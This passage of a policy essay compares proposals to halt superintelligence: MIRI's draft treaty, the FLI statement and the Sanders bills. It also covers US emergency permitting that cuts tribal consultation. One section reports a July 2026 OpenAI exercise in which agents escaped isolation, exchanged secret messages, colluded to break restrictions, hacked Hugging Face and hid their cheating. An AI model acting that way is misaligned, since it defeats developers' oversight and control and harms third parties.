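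A definition in Article II makes the conflict worse by requiring members to assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization wants to create superintelligence. Suppose a country outside the agreement wanted to improve its schools and trained a model using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Members would have to treat this as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity. The country would have no formal way to contest the charge, because only members could use the draft's dispute procedure.

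Supporters could look for a duty that does not depend on the treaty. Under customary law, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states, and a lethal superintelligence would harm them. But this general duty doesn't set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a government that doubted the danger would deny that it was knowingly risking anything. If nearly every country followed the draft's rules for years and considered them binding, those rules might become customary law, although a country that had objected throughout could still claim an exemption.

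The UN Security Council offers a firmer basis for acting against a country that has left a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite its 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. Those sanctions bound North Korea because it was still a UN member. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps before force, but treaty members could go ahead without its approval.

### When members could use force

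Article XII allows Protective Actions against any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member would need credible evidence that the target was trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the rules, or was about to try. The action would also have to be necessary and proportionate.

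Force is meant to be a last resort, so except in emergencies members would first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council. They could not use an attack as a pretext for regime change, taking resources, or annexing territory. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the activity had ended, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips.

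These improve on Yudkowsky's 2023 article. Scher and colleagues think many treaties leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them openly deters cheating and makes abuse easier to limit.

But any member could decide on its own that the conditions were met. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards, so the most alarmed government could still act on everyone's behalf, as in the unilateralist's curse. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could probably veto a finding against itself. Other members would have promised not to retaliate or impose sanctions if the attack met the requirements.

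Protection for civilians is weak. Attackers would have to minimize harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The draft has no clause on compensating people injured in a mistaken attack, although an appendix suggests that governments could compensate the owners of chips.

### The costs that Scher and colleagues admit

They acknowledge in their introduction that the agreement would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create "some pathways for authoritarian risk".

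Scher and colleagues grant that governments could misuse centralized chips and records of researchers' work for authoritarian ends. But they expect a race to be worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply has a gap, because Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. If they are right, those few people would never have that power, and the alternative to the agreement would be extinction. The reply is most useful to someone unsure which outcome to expect.

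Scher and colleagues add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research, which shows that governments can do such things. People whom a government has spied on for bad reasons may draw a different lesson, and the paper doesn't discuss any of them. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, but leave the details to each government.

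Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as less intrusive than the alternative. Without a ban, better methods would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. They doubt that anyone could do this and consider it morally undesirable. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' usual progress at once.

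This is a good argument for some ban, but not necessarily for one with such flexible boundaries. A researcher would have to know whether an idea might "significantly" increase a model's abilities, which is often impossible before trying it. The head of the technical body could also immediately change the boundaries for up to thirty days if delay would create a security risk.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They also reject a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it.

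The halt could end after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and experts broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues suggest further conditions, such as controls against misuse, but they do not include public approval. This is surprising because their introduction cites a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it.

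### Revisions and criticism

The draft's main limits have stayed the same. MIRI repeated the thresholds and the 16-chip rule in May 2026, and the conference version came out that July with its abstract unchanged. MIRI's argument about politics has become a little more hopeful. MIRI now says that governments often lack the will for a policy until that suddenly changes, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change their minds.

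The team's later research has focused on how the limits could fail. In April 2026 MIRI examined whether violators could train a large model across many hidden sites. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day if they worked together perfectly. In practice, slow connections between the sites would cause long delays, but these delays could shrink as methods improve. Another project, from August, looked at systems that become more capable by doing more computation each time someone uses them, and a limit on training would not directly restrict this computation.

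Other critics object to the plan's aims. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* advocates a slowdown instead, with inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centers. Online, people who favor a slower, supervised build-up of AI have complained that the MIRI plan has no exit strategy. Its defenders reply that the plan's two-member Council could relax the rules as safety research advanced. That is true, but either member could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to agree.

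The forum writer eva b proposes a rival plan led by middle powers. They would form a coalition to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, because they can't count on a dominant superpower to respect their independence. The MIRI draft's rules on training, chips and research are compatible with this plan, so they don't require a council of two, though a coalition without the United States and China would find them much harder to enforce.

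### Whose precedents?

Whyte's charge of unprecedentedness does not easily fit Scher and colleagues, who give precedents for nearly every article of their treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its members scrap warships, so governments have accepted limits below what they already had. International inspectors run more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. Scher and colleagues add that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work against superintelligence.

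Nearly all these examples come from governments, especially powerful ones. People who lived under the measures might describe them differently. For instance, the draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground American and Soviet nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. The United States kept testing until 1992 beneath Nevada land that the Western Shoshone claim. The treaty limited the size of the explosions but did not restore the Western Shoshone's land or give them a say in its use.

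The precedents for Protective Actions have the same defect. They include the Stuxnet worm, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Scher and colleagues describe what each operation was supposed to achieve, but not what happened to Iraqi or Iranian civilians. Their experience would help anyone writing a better rule on collateral harm.

A few examples come closest to being precedents from the people who had to live with a restriction. In 1975, biologists set limits on their own recombinant DNA research. From 1994, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which gave people under suspicion a reason to cooperate. But the people in both cases were scientists whose skills governments valued or feared.

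The draft and its notes do not mention Indigenous peoples, and they mention local communities only as civilians whom an attacker should try to spare. Yet members would move small clusters into secure facilities and might have to build more space for them. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites, which avoids one way of putting the danger on thinly populated land. But they expect in an appendix that some large clusters may eventually move away from cities, and no article requires governments to consult the people who live where the chips would go.

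The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which diplomats adopted in 2017, does better. Its preamble recognizes the disproportionate impact of nuclear weapons activities on Indigenous peoples, and the treaty obliges its members to help victims of nuclear use and testing within their jurisdiction. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so it is poor evidence of what the great powers will accept. But it shows that a treaty about a danger to all humanity can also name the people whom earlier policies harmed.

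### How the draft fares on the five questions

MIRI calls the technology unprecedented but reasonably thinks that governments know how to solve this kind of problem. Its companion essay, *The Coalition* (2025), comes closer to the attitude Whyte criticizes. The essay compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies and argues that under a serious threat "historical grievances become a luxury that can no longer be afforded". The grievances in question are between governments, and the alliance against Hitler was certainly worth making. But during that war the US government moved about 880 Unangax̂, the Indigenous people of the Aleutian and Pribilof Islands, to camps in southeast Alaska, where around a tenth of them died. Their grievance is a reason to include better protections in the next emergency agreement.

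The halt is meant to replace haste with time for careful work. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised governments against smaller first steps because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". The November 2025 draft describes a possible gradual path, starting with joint American and Chinese declarations and the exchange of information. But Article XII still allows haste to excuse harm, because it would let a government skip sanctions and attack in an emergency.

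AI companies and their investors, who helped create the danger, would bear much of the immediate losses. Researchers would lose their line of work, though MIRI wants to fund safer positions for them. Patients who might have benefited from better AI would also lose something, as would countries that stayed outside the treaty and had never tried to build a powerful system. People near a target could be killed.

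The draft depends on states' consent far more than a pivotal act does, because states could refuse to sign. After signing, they would have less say, because two governments could change the rules for all the others. A government could also join without a vote or any consultation within its country. If it put a data center on Indigenous land, the draft would not require it to obtain free, prior and informed consent, although other commitments might.

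*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) explains that the treaty allows only five states to possess nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, calls this division a "fissure" in the treaty. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher summarized the bargain as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while other countries get nuclear power in compensation. His draft treaty on superintelligence is fairer in this respect, since the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everybody else. But they would also decide what the limits were, who could exceed them, and when the halt could end.

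## Bans that ask for public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public supported lifting it. Scher and colleagues cited the statement but left that condition out of their own treaty. In 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed two laws in a similar spirit, one to stop the building of data centers and the other to make superintelligence a crime. Supporters of these three proposals say that the public should decide, whereas a pivotal act would bypass the public entirely.

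### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety, no open letter about AI safety has had a broader group of signatories. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. Still, the signatories chose themselves and make up about one in 110,000 people alive. When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, it complained that companies were pursuing the technology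 without "broad public consent".

The ban would continue if only one of the two conditions were met. Scientists might agree that they could control a superintelligence while most people still didn't want one, perhaps because they expected to lose their jobs or distrusted whoever would own it. Or a company might win over the public while most experts still thought its system unsafe. The statement doesn't specify who counts as the public, how much support counts as strong, or who would measure it. A vote at the UN, a referendum in the United States and a poll in every country could all give different answers.

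Consent is also needed only to end the ban, not to begin it. This looks one-sided, because a ban also affects patients whom better AI might have cured. Supporters could reply that people normally need others' agreement to put them in danger, but not to hold back. They could add that the public can lift a ban it regrets, but may be unable to switch off a superintelligence it regrets. These are good reasons to put the heavier burden on those who want to build, but they are weaker if the ban lasts for decades, since lifting it would not bring back people who had died waiting for a cure.

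### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on March 25. If enacted, it would immediately ban building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States and halt work on unfinished ones. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI at scale, as well as any site that both draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very power-hungry computer racks.

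The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed a long list of protections and expressly lifted it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before companies released them. Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers would have to create union jobs, and they could not receive subsidies, raise anyone's electricity bill, or harm the environment. Taken literally, the environmental condition could make the moratorium permanent, because it is hard to imagine a large data center that does no environmental harm.

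The bill is a weak way to prevent superintelligence, though. Companies could keep training bigger models in the data centers they already have. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, after four years the same chips would do the work of 81 times as many.

Under the bill, communities that a new or upgraded data center would affect must be "empowered to approve or reject" it. This is much stronger than a right to attend a hearing, and closer to free, prior and informed consent than anything in MIRI's draft agreement. But the bill does not define an affected community. If the county is the community, residents who want the tax revenue could outvote the few families next to the site, and people downstream who share its water might get no vote. People already living beside a data center would gain a say over upgrades, but otherwise they would get quarterly government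 reports on matters such as its noise, water use and emissions.

The bill does not mention tribal nations. A tribe could presumably count as an affected community, but it is also a government with its own treaties and legal relationship with the United States. The bill does not specify whether a tribe's refusal would stand if the surrounding county approved a project. It also has no exception for a tribe that wants to build its own data center.

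People abroad would have even less say. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have all of those laws, so most of these exports would stop immediately. A hospital network in Ghana that wanted to run its own large AI system might have to wait until Ghana's parliament adopted protections that American legislators had chosen. The bill does not provide for asking Ghanaians whether they want those protections, though they might welcome them.

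### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a second bill, which they unveiled on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence has changed. Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

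The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the highest limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor advanced systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

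Casar also told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because a ban on every system that can deceive people could cover systems far less capable than superintelligence.

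People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty." They do not define the term in their summary, but it usually means the state forces a company to dissolve.

They want a worldwide ban. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Their summary does not mention military force. This avoids the worst danger in Yudkowsky's proposal, but a country with enough chips of its own could refuse every agreement and keep working toward superintelligence.

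Neither bill has become law. The Senate referred the moratorium to its commerce committee, and it appears to have stayed there. The superintelligence ban had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of any AI safety law before the November election might be remote. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce them.

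### The July break-in

Sanders and Casar based much of their case on an incident during a safety exercise at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says more than 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". The office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

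The agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and admitted to one another that they were violating instructions.

The incident strongly supports the sponsors' claim that AI companies can lose control of their systems. It also resembles, on a small scale, the gap Yudkowsky fears between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. It is much weaker evidence that a future system will kill everyone. The incident supports some parts of the bill better than others. A pause or stricter testing rules might have prevented the break-in, but the permanent ban would have done so only if its definition covered the agents involved.

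### What a majority of Americans could agree to

The Future of Life Institute published polling alongside its statement. According to a comment under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post about the launch, 64 percent of those polled thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Futurism's *Steves Unite* adds that more than 73 percent of Americans wanted robust regulation.

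Small differences in wording could matter a lot. In Futurism's paraphrase, developers would have to prove superintelligence safe "or" controllable, but the statement requires both. Someone who agrees that nobody should build it before it is proven safe may want a permanent ban, or may expect the proof next year. They may also never have considered whether to imprison researchers or cut off chips to other countries. The institute was also campaigning for a ban, so a poll by an organization with no stake in the result would be better evidence.

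In a survey by the Associated Press, the research center NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 percent of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. This concern may help explain the appeal of a data center moratorium, but people can worry about water or electricity prices without agreeing to a ban meant to prevent extinction.

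Suppose a perfect poll found that 64 percent of Americans favored a ban. In a democracy, that could be a good reason for Congress to pass one, and the law would also bind the other 36 percent. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, so even if American children agreed in the same proportion, the supporters would be less than 3 percent of humanity.

How much this matters depends on what Americans are agreeing to. If they refuse to let their own companies build a superintelligence, they protect foreigners who would have died with them, and they hardly need those foreigners' permission. If they voted to build one, they would be accepting a risk of death for billions of people who had no vote. A national majority therefore has a much better claim to refuse superintelligence than to approve it. But this reasoning doesn't extend to every measure that accompanies a ban,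 since Americans can't agree on behalf of Ghanaians that Ghana should go without chips.

A majority can also sacrifice a minority at home. Most Americans might well have voted for the dam that flooded Celilo Falls. The moratorium bill guards against this by letting affected communities decide for themselves, provided that whoever draws their boundaries includes the people with the most to lose.

### The case against the bans

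Critics have good reason to doubt the definition. On the day Sanders announced the superintelligence ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The summary published that day would have banned even a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. The final wording is narrower but still broader than the Future of Life Institute's. The bill would ban an AI that did better than people at 60 of 100 kinds of mental work and worse at the rest, because it would beat them at most tasks. That AI would fall well short of the institute's standard, which is outperforming all humans at essentially everything.

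It also matters which people the AI has to beat. A model may write better legal briefs than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. Developers need to know which comparison applies when a mistake could mean 20 years in prison. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow. A list of tests and passing scores would help, but companies might then design systems to score just below the limit.

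The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the whole idea of a ban. In its response to the announcement, ITIF (2026) argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative. More capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. ITIF wants safety research to continue alongside development. It also expects China to keep building advanced AI whatever the United States does, so a ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

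Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Donald Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping. This is a good precedent for an agreement between rivals but a poor one for the order of events in the bill. The American pause would start before China had promised anything, whereas Reagan did not scrap his missiles before seeking a treaty. Casar acknowledges that some critics, including people in the industry, object to a pause without an international agreement. The moratorium bill's findings give this objection some support, since according to them the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic would favor a pause or slowdown if others joined in.

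But ITIF goes too far when it claims that an American ban would do nothing about the risks. If American companies are ahead, as Trump told the UN they are, the first dangerous system is more likely to come from one of them, and stopping them would at least buy time. How much time depends on how quickly Chinese developers could catch up. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than loss of control would still oppose the ban.

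Other people suspect that the urgency is manufactured. Axios reports the view that predictions of doom are another form of hype for the AI industry and that society should focus on how the technology affects people now. The moratorium bill lends this suspicion some support. It opens by quoting or describing ten people as evidence of the danger. Nine of them founded or run large companies, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, and the tenth is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Members of Congress would be declaring an emergency largely on the word of executives, many of whom profit when people believe that AI is enormously powerful.

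This is a reason to check the executives' predictions, but it does not make them false. Some employees of AI companies also support the superintelligence ban, even though they could lose their jobs as a result. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Hype is also a poor explanation for the July break-in, which embarrassed OpenAI and gave its critics an argument for closing the company down.

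Even some safety advocates think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal.

### A week of calls at the United Nations

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, which *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts. On Monday, September 21, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face attack. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed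 for stronger controls.

Trump, by contrast, rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Most of these calls stopped short of a ban. A government can pace AI or keep it under human control while its companies keep building more capable systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME that Wednesday, Miotti (2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm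 and exclude unsafe companies from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

Aguirre's four demands do not include the public approval that the institute sought eleven months earlier. He wrote that every country "must immediately implement and enforce" them. He may have assumed that governments speak for their citizens, but the institute had asked for public buy-in as a separate condition. The week's debate took place mainly among governments, experts and companies. Twenty-two countries are about a ninth of the UN's membership, and a president's speech does not show what the country's people would accept.

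### The five questions put to the bans

Sanders regards the danger as new, calling the scale, scope and speed of the change "unprecedented" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). But he and Casar mostly propose familiar remedies. They compare AI with nuclear weapons and food trucks, and they want AI to need government approval before release, as medicines do. Their list of protections for communities suggests that they have learned from industries that promised jobs and left people with pollution and higher bills, though they do not mention what Indigenous nations learned from such projects.

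Both bills would act quickly, but the harm they accept for speed is mostly economic. Neither would involve bombing buildings, and the pause is meant to give officials time to write careful rules. The haste is clearest in the criminal provisions. The sponsors announced prison sentences on September 3, along with a definition that they changed before releasing the bill. A prosecutor could do serious harm with a badly drafted criminal law, even if everyone agreed that superintelligence was dangerous.

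AI companies, their investors and their researchers would be the first to lose, and many of them helped create the danger. Construction workers on half-built sites would also lose their jobs, and the moratorium bill offers them union work only if building starts again. Casar speaks hopefully of "medical breakthroughs" from AI that the bill does not restrict, but patients might lose breakthroughs that only a more advanced system would have found. Foreign buyers who had no part in the race would lose access to hardware.

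The three proposals differ in how much public consent they require. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition of lifting the ban. The moratorium gives affected communities a veto over particular buildings but not over the AI trained inside them. The superintelligence ban gives the public a role only through Congress, and its pause would end when the new department was ready, even if people were still uncomfortable with advanced AI. Sanders says that Americans and "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future, but the bill includes people abroad only through agreements among governments.

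All three would take power from AI companies, as Sanders intends, and the two bills would give much of it to the federal government. Federal officials would decide which companies could build advanced AI and which countries had good enough laws to receive American hardware. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar also count "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. An AI that overthrew any government would be frightening, and it would endanger Indigenous people in the United States too. But the U.S. government took their land and tried to break up their families, so they have reason to object when it equates its own survival with everyone's freedom.

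## The emergency used to speed AI up

The US government already treats AI as urgent, but mainly uses that urgency to justify building faster. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that speeds up federal reviews of power lines, pipelines, mines and data centers. The Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that he presented it as a way to compete with China. Supporters of this race share Yudkowsky's belief that there is little time, but they fear losing to another country, while he fears a machine that nobody can control.

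### Why a rival must not win

Supporters of racing believe that whichever country leads in AI will have military and economic power over the others, and that China will keep building AI no matter what the United States does. AI needs data centers that use a great deal of electricity, but American companies can wait years for permission to build power plants and power lines. Supporters therefore think that every year officials spend on a permit helps China.

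Trump used part of this argument in his order *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He warned that energy shortages left the country vulnerable to hostile foreign actors and would soon get much worse because of the demand for power from "the next generation of technology". The order names neither AI nor China, but E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* linked it to the needs of the technology industry. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the blunter title Winning the Race. According to the plan, as quoted in the law firm White & Case's summary, *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*, environmental permits and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build what AI needs.

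In his order on data centers, signed the day the firm described the plan, Trump promises to take the United States "further into the lead". If the country is already ahead, it is not obvious why it has to act within weeks. Supporters can answer that a lead in a fast-moving technology may not last, and that nobody can build a power plant quickly once the lead is gone.

### The shortened reviews

The Department of the Interior (2025), which manages about a fifth of the land in the United States, announced its emergency procedures on April 23, 2025. The department's secretary, Doug Burgum, said, "The United States cannot afford to wait." The department cut the time for environmental reviews by about 96 percent.

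| Subject of the review | Before | Under the emergency | Who can comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller environmental effects | Up to a year | About 14 days | Not the public |
| Significant environmental effects | About two years | About 28 days | The public, including at a meeting |
| Historic and sacred places | Consultation in several steps | Seven days for comments | Tribes and preservation officials |
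| Endangered species | Consultation before a decision | Notice to the wildlife service, then a decision | – |

A company has to ask for this treatment, and officials can refuse. The procedures cover fossil fuels, uranium, hydropower, critical minerals and power lines, but not data centers themselves. A gas plant that served a data center could qualify if it needed approval from the Department of the Interior. The department notes that other agencies may take longer than 28 days on their own permits.

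Solar and wind projects are not eligible. The department explains that Trump's declaration doesn't list them and that he wants reliable energy. The explanation is partly reasonable, since solar panels produce nothing at night, but a government desperate for electricity would probably want them quickly too.

The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order Trump issued on July 23, covers AI projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that supply them. In it, Trump told agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review. The order does not rely on the energy emergency or set a time limit for reviewing a project. Federal loans and grants that cover less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review, so a $900 million federal loan for a $2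 billion data center would normally not trigger one. Trump also told officials to offer sites on federal land "after consultation with industry", but did not mention consulting tribes.

### What seven days does to consultation

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to consider a project's effects on historic places, including places of religious and cultural importance to tribes, before approving or paying for it. Normally the agency marks out the affected area, identifies the historic places there, judges whether the project would harm them, and looks for ways to avoid or reduce the harm, consulting tribes along the way. A tribe can point out a burial ground before construction reaches it, but it cannot veto the project, so even the full process falls well short of free, prior and informed consent.

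Under the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Process for Section 106 Compliance* (2025), officials notify the tribes, wait seven days for comments and then decide. The company promises to avoid or minimize harm "to the extent prudent and feasible". To walk the route of a 226-mile power line in that week, someone would have to cover about 32 miles a day, and would also need time to talk to elders and report to a tribal council.

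The federal Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, or ACHP, wrote the rule that allows this shortcut. The rule normally applies only to projects that begin within 30 days of a disaster or emergency declaration. The council extended that period to cover the whole energy emergency, but encouraged agencies to give people more time where they could.

NATHPO (2025), the association of tribal historic preservation officers, objected that the work would fall on 228 officers and denied that there was an energy emergency. According to the *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, the Interior Department did not seek public comment on the new environmental procedures. It wrote to tribal leaders about the emergency procedures on May 1, eight days after announcing them. USET SPF (2025), an intertribal organization, says the department added the subject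 to a consultation it was already holding on its own reorganization. Tribes therefore had no chance to comment on how the government would consult them until after it had decided.

### A power line through the Sandhills

A dispute over a Nebraska power line shows what happens when a tribe challenges the shortcut. In 2012 a regional grid organization decided that the state needed a new high-voltage line. The Nebraska Public Power District planned a 226-mile, $835 million line through the Sandhills, a region of grass-covered dunes. It is the kind of project that Trump wanted to speed up, though it was not for a particular data center.

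Judge Nina Wang of the US District Court for the District of Colorado recounts the history in *Order on Petitioners' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The utility applied to the US Fish and Wildlife Service for a permit because construction would affect an endangered burying beetle. Section 106 applied to the line only because of that application. Opponents sued, and in 2020 another judge threw out part of the first permit. In 2023 the service began consulting tribes about a new one.

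The tribes and officials were still identifying the places that the line might damage when Trump declared the emergency. They carried on as before for another seven months, until the utility asked to use the emergency procedure on August 22, 2025. The service took 144 days to agree, even though the procedure is for projects considered too urgent for ordinary consultation. It ended the talks and issued the permit four weeks later, leaving the tribes to monitor construction at five places along the route.

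The Rosebud Sioux Tribe sued in March 2026 along with conservation groups and landowners. On June 8 Wang declined to consider whether the energy emergency was real. Congress lets the president declare emergencies, and she knew of no case in which a court had reviewed the merits of a declaration. But under the rule, an agency may use the shortcut only for "an essential and immediate response" to the emergency, and the service had approved the line without discussing whether it met that requirement.

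The utility warned that a year's delay would cost it more than $100 million. Wang thought the utility was partly responsible for that cost because it had started work early. She also thought the tribe would otherwise lose its right to take part in the decision, which money could not replace. She blocked the emergency approval and the permit.

Her ruling gives tribes limited protection because she did not stop construction of the line itself, and an agency that loses for giving no reasons can supply them later. In Law360's *Nebraska Utility Seeks To Lift Block On Power Line Permit*, the utility argues that a supplemental memo now explains why the line is essential. In Law360's *Tribe, Enviros Say Utility Flouted Nebraska Power Line Block*, the tribe and its allies reply that the government has again ignored important parts of the problem, and they want a decision before construction starts.

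The case gives some support to Whyte's claim that consent can be faster. The utility took a shortcut to save time but then expected a year's delay. Still, the ordinary consultation had already lasted more than two years, and nobody knows when it would have finished.

### From emergency procedure to ordinary law

The Interior Department promised to return to the standard process once the emergency ended, but that process is changing too. According to the consultancy ESA, the department issued an order on August 20, 2026, that makes its consultation deadlines stricter. Trump then signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) in December. *Native voices decry passing of sweeping infrastructure bill* (Schafer, 2026) reports that the House had passed it two days earlier by 249 votes to 176.

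BAAJA would rewrite Section 106. *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations* (Barrington, 2026), a critique for tribal advocates, examines the October version. Agencies "may consult" tribes when identifying historic places but would not have to. An agency would decide alone whether a project would do harm, and a tribe that missed a 30-day deadline would lose its chance to respond. No court could halt a project for violating Section 106. If that last provision became law, a tribe in the Rosebud Sioux's position could lose the site even after winning its case.

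Supporters argued that the bill would protect tribes by putting their role into law just as the administration was trying to weaken it by regulation. This is a reasonable strategy if the alternative is worse. But the Institute for Progress, which defended the bill, had criticized the administration's draft regulation for giving tribes only 60 days to review an agency's findings, and Barrington notes that the bill gives them 30.

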